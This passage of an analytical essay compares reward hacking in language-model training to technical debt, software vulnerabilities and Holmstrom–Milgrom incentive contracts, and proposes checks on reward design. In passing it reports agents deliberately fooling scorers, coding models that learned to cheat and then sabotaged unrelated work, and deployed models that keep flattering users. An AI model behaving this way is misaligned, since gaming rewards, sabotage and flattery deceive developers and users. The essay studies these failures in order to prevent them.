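Unpredictability alone is not a good reason to give up the word "debt", because debt researchers already have terms for uncertain consequences. Schmid (2013), in *On the limits of the technical debt metaphor*, warned that stretching the metaphor too far was sidetracking research. Graf-Vlachy and Wagner (2023), in *The Type to Take Out a Loan?*, report that he distinguished "potential technical debt", which he called "akin to a risk", from "effective technical debt", the part that a system's later development will make someone deal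 with. Debt researchers also use the term "interest probability", which *Identification and Measurement of Technical Debt Requirements in Software Development* (2021) defines as the likelihood that an unpaid debt will make other work more expensive over some period.

Schmid's distinction between potential and effective debt applies well to rewards. A loophole that the policy never samples is potential debt, and it becomes effective once training starts to reinforce it. In software, people's later plans determine which debts become effective, and Matts suggests using a forecast of those plans to choose what to clean up. For a reward there is no such plan, only estimates of how often the policy produces known exploits.

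In *Strategic Technical Debt*, Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari (2026) treat the developer as holding the option instead of selling it. Suppose a quick prototype takes 20 days, a solid version takes 50, and cleaning up the prototype would take 60. If the product has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding, and only a successful product needs the clean-up, the shortcut saves 30 days now and adds an expected 18 later. But a solid version also leaves more to reuse if the product fails. If that is worth 20 days, the shortcut's expected loss rises to 18 + 0.7 × 20 = 32 days, which is more than it saves, so the solid version is better. The paper is theoretical and has no data yet.

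Their argument for borrowing has an exception that covers most reward shortcuts. They call a shortcut "epistemic debt" if it spoils the information an experiment was meant to provide, and they advise developers never to take shortcuts in measurement. In a training run, the reward is the measurement that the policy learns from. A team that tests a new training method with a careless reward may reject a good method or keep a bad one, even if it later discards the trained model.

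### A vulnerability and something that finds it

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes reward hacking as an agent finding and exploiting flaws in a reward or task, much like an attacker exploiting a software vulnerability. A vulnerability can remain in a program for years without doing harm. Its danger depends on how hard somebody looks for it, and debt has no counterpart to that person. The two ideas can still be combined. *Assessing Smart Contracts Security Technical Debts* (2021) notes that researchers have used debt to rank security weaknesses and to estimate the business cost if someone exploits them.

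In security engineering, the attack surface is all the places where an attacker could try something. Lin, a former head of Alibaba's Qwen team, has written that better tools "enlarge the attack surface for spurious optimization". Wang and Huang (2026) quote him in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* and quantify the point. With T tools, developers have at least one thing to check per tool, plus one for every pair of tools that interact. If half of all pairs interact, that minimum is T + T(T − 1)/4.

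| Tools | Things to check | Share covered by one check per tool |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 115 | 17% |
| 50 | about 660 | 8% |

Wang and Huang conclude that coverage falls towards zero unless evaluation resources grow as fast as the square of the number of tools. They assume that each item evaluated needs its own share of those resources. But one test of a whole task can check several interactions at once, so coverage may fall more slowly in practice.

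The comparison breaks down because the "attacker" here is the product itself. A company can block an intruder's account or call the police, but developers can't shut out the product's search for high scores, because the same search produces the good answers. That search also needs no intent. The word "attacker" is apt when agents deliberately work on fooling a scorer, as in the Hugging Face incident, but ordinary reinforcement is closer to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to see which ones break it. Fuzzing needs no intent either, but its discoveries go into a bug report, while a policy's discoveries become part of how it behaves.

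Developers have an advantage over most defenders because they can record every output the policy produces in training and stop the run at any time, whereas an intruder usually hides.

### Paying for one task out of two

The closest match to the mechanism comes from economics. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argued that employers so often pay fixed wages, even when they could measure results, because most jobs involve several tasks and paying for one affects the effort that goes into the others. Their example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking because the tests measure only basic skills.

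In the model, a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into thinking skills, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The school pays a bonus of α for each unit of basic skills and can't measure thinking skills at all. The teacher increases each kind of effort until the cost of a little more equals the pay for it:

∂C/∂t₁ = α and ∂C/∂t₂ = 0

Teachers get some satisfaction from teaching, so they do both tasks even without a bonus. For illustration, let the cost be

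C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 15(t₁ + t₂)

The last term is the satisfaction. The t₁t₂ term means that work on one task makes work on the other more tiring. Solving the two equations gives t₁ = 10 + 4α/3 and t₂ = 10 − 2α/3. Suppose a unit of basic skills is worth 6 to the school and a unit of thinking skills is worth 18.

| Bonus | Effort on basic skills | Effort on thinking skills | Value to the school |
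|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 240 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 | 228 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 216 |
| 15 | 30 | 0 | 180 |

The teacher works harder in every row, and the school gets less. The teacher spends less time on thinking skills, even though the bonus doesn't penalize them, because the extra work on basic skills makes each hour of teaching thinking skills more tiring, and the bonus doesn't pay for those hours.

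If the school can measure basic skills exactly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus is

α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of the two tasks, C₁₂ is how much a unit of one kind of effort raises the cost of adding more of the other, and C₂₂ is how much a unit of thinking-skills effort raises the cost of adding more of it. Here the result is 6 − 18 × 0.5 = −3, so even a useful, perfectly measured task should earn no bonus. If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and a bonus increases both kinds of effort.

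Economists call tasks that compete in this way substitutes and tasks that help each other complements. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) connects this distinction to the problem of designing rewards from imperfect proxies. The distinction also helps explain the short guesses in Li and colleagues' experiments. When a model has to write out its steps, brevity and correctness are substitutes, because a shorter answer leaves fewer tokens for the steps.

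The idea of treating a reward as a contract is not new. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) traces it to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who in 2019 explained reward hacking as the result of an incomplete contract, one that leaves out some of what the employer wants. Wang and Huang turned this into a formula. If a quality has true weight w and the reward gives it weight r, the policy behaves as if its weight were

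λr + (1 − λ)w

where λ is how far the reward signal, as opposed to the developers' real objective, drives the policy's behaviour. A quality that the reward leaves out gets only (1 − λ)w. Take two equally valuable qualities, each improving with the square root of the effort spent on it, and a reward that scores only one, at its true weight. The ideal split of effort is half and half. With λ at 0.5, the scored quality gets 80 per cent of the effort, and with λ at 0.8 it gets 96 per cent.

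Wang and Huang suggest ranking qualities by their effective weight divided by their true weight before releasing a model, to predict where it is likely to fall short. That could reveal a reward that gives too much weight to length or friendliness. But all the unscored qualities rank equal last, so the ranking can't show which of them will fall furthest short, and it can't include one that nobody thought of. In their basic model, each quality also depends only on the effort put into it, which leaves out the complements that Holmstrom and Milgrom allowed for.

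According to the 1991 paper, employers can weaken the incentive for the measured task, give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, or restrict what employees may do when their main work is hard to measure. For a language model, the equivalents would be to train less hard on the measurable component, use separate models for, say, solving a problem and shortening the answer, and limit an agent's tools.

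The comparison fails because training changes the policy's dispositions, whereas a contract changes the teacher's incentives but not her preferences. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, she returns to 10 and 10 as soon as the school cancels the bonus, but a trained habit can continue after the reward is gone. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that an incentive has no effect unless it enters the agent's decision problem. A deployed model that flatters its users typically earns no reward for doing so, but keeps flattering them. Dispositions can also spread to other situations, as they did in the coding models that learned to cheat and then sabotaged unrelated work. Nothing in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would make a teacher who drills pupils for a test dishonest elsewhere.

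### Which debt practices still work

Programmers usually run their checks after someone makes a change. A policy changes at every training step without anyone editing it, so a team that borrows these practices has to schedule them by amount of training as well as by edits.

**Removing one component at a time.** Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly testing a prediction model with each input left out, to find the ones it doesn't need. Doing this for a reward takes far more compute, because the team has to retrain the policy without each component. It can catch interactions that testing new components separately would miss. In the invented version of the GPT-4o update, where either new signal alone looked safe, removing one of the two from the full reward makes the flattery disappear, which shows that the combination caused it. If three such signals each score flattery 0.15 higher than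 frankness, and the primary signal scores frankness 0.20 higher, flattery scores 0.25 higher overall and still 0.10 higher after any one of the three is removed. The team would wrongly clear each signal, so it should also remove related signals as a group. The runs need to be long enough for a slow exploit to appear, and the team has to compare them on an independent measure because their rewards differ.

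**Versioning reward signals.** *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) lists versioned data and models among the standard remedies for debt in prediction systems. A team that freezes its reward models, judge prompts and scoring scripts, and records which version trained each checkpoint, can tell whether the policy or the scoring changed. The Reward Reports that Gilbert and colleagues propose would add a record of which feedback and metrics the designers considered, why they chose the reward, and what should prompt them to revise the report.

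A frozen reward lets the policy keep learning to exploit the same errors, whereas a stable input almost always helps a prediction system. The team therefore needs to plan updates, collecting new judgments of the current policy's outputs and retraining the reward model on them. According to *Proof-of-Use* (2025), repeated rounds of these updates reduce overoptimization, with diminishing returns. Scoring a fixed set of responses with both the old and new reward models keeps the results comparable.

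**Deleting components of little value** is at least as well justified for rewards as for inputs, because every unnecessary component has to be maintained and might be exploited. But judging a component's value from a log is risky. Suppose an exploit would otherwise earn 5β more than ordinary responses, and a penalty of 5β cancels the advantage. The exploit stays at 0.1 per cent of responses, and the penalty lowers the average reward by only 0.005β, which looks negligible. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would use the exploit about 13 per cent of the time. A penalty that rarely applies may therefore be either unnecessary or fully effective, and only a training run without it can show which.

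**End-to-end tests.** Testing whole tasks catches failures in how parts work together, even when each part passes its own tests. Hydari and colleagues recommend running a "golden dataset" of important requests and awkward cases before and after every change, and comparing the agent's recorded steps. This works well for detecting when a new version has broken something. It works less well for a policy under training, because a fixed set covers only the failures somebody anticipated, and training keeps moving the policy towards whatever scores well. The team should keep adding cases from the policy's highest-scoring outputs, and should reserve some tests that it never uses to choose between rewards.

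Teams usually deal with undeclared consumers, which use a policy's outputs without its owner's knowledge, by keeping a register of the datasets and models that use those outputs. A register would have helped OpenAI trace the spread of its goblin outputs, but it can't cover people who copy outputs from the web. Reward training makes reuse riskier because teams tend to keep the outputs that scored best. If 2 per cent of responses exploit a flaw in the reward and all of them rank at the top, keeping the best 5 per cent for fine-tuning produces a dataset that is 40 per cent exploits. Teams should therefore label each stored output with its checkpoint and reward version, so that they can find the affected examples when they discover a flaw.

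Two further safeguards have no real equivalent in debt management. One is a limit on optimization, such as a maximum KL divergence or a rule for stopping when an independent score falls. The other is a search for exploits before training, for example by drawing thousands of samples from the starting model and reading those with the highest reward. The design should also credit secondary rewards only when the main one succeeds, from the start.

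### A stock of debt and a recurring tax

Researchers are still coining new debt terms. Hydari and colleagues define agentic technical debt as the liability that builds up when teams patch together an agent's prompts, memory, tools and controls faster than they can validate them. One of them saw an insurance company run separate agents for car, home and life policies one after another. The workflow worked, but each agent added delay, and changing one step could require revalidating the whole chain.

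*Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (2026) separates agentic technical debt, which accumulates, from a "stochastic tax", the recurring cost of keeping an unpredictable agent within acceptable limits. Interest stops when a team pays off its debt, but the tax continues because even a well-designed agent can act differently on the same request. The paper measures the tax by adding up eight kinds of cost, including monitoring, retries and human review, and dividing by the number of completed transactions. For example, if an agent that processes 10,000 invoices a month costs $12,500 to supervise, the tax is $1.25 per invoice. If tidying its prompts and tools saves $3,000 in retries and reviews, the tax falls to $0.95. The 30 cents saved were due to debt, and the rest would remain. These figures are invented, and the paper also illustrates its method with a simulation, so neither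 shows how large the tax is in real companies.

"Tax" is a better word than "interest" for the work of checking a policy during training, since developers have to keep doing it even when they know of no flaw in the reward. Hydari and colleagues attribute their tax to randomness in the agent's behaviour. The reason here is different, because a policy that always gave the same answer to the same prompt would still need independent checks if its developers kept training it on an imperfect reward.

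Their equation for debt shows what the extended vocabulary still leaves out. In simplified form, it is

next period's debt = current debt − repairs + new shortcuts + effects of platform changes

The shortcut term is zero if the team changes nothing, and the platform term is zero if the underlying model and services stay the same. If both are zero, an unrepaired debt score of 0.2 would stay at 0.2, like Fowler's muddled but stable module. To describe a flawed reward, the equation would need an additional term that can grow with each training update even when nobody changes the code, the reward or the platform.
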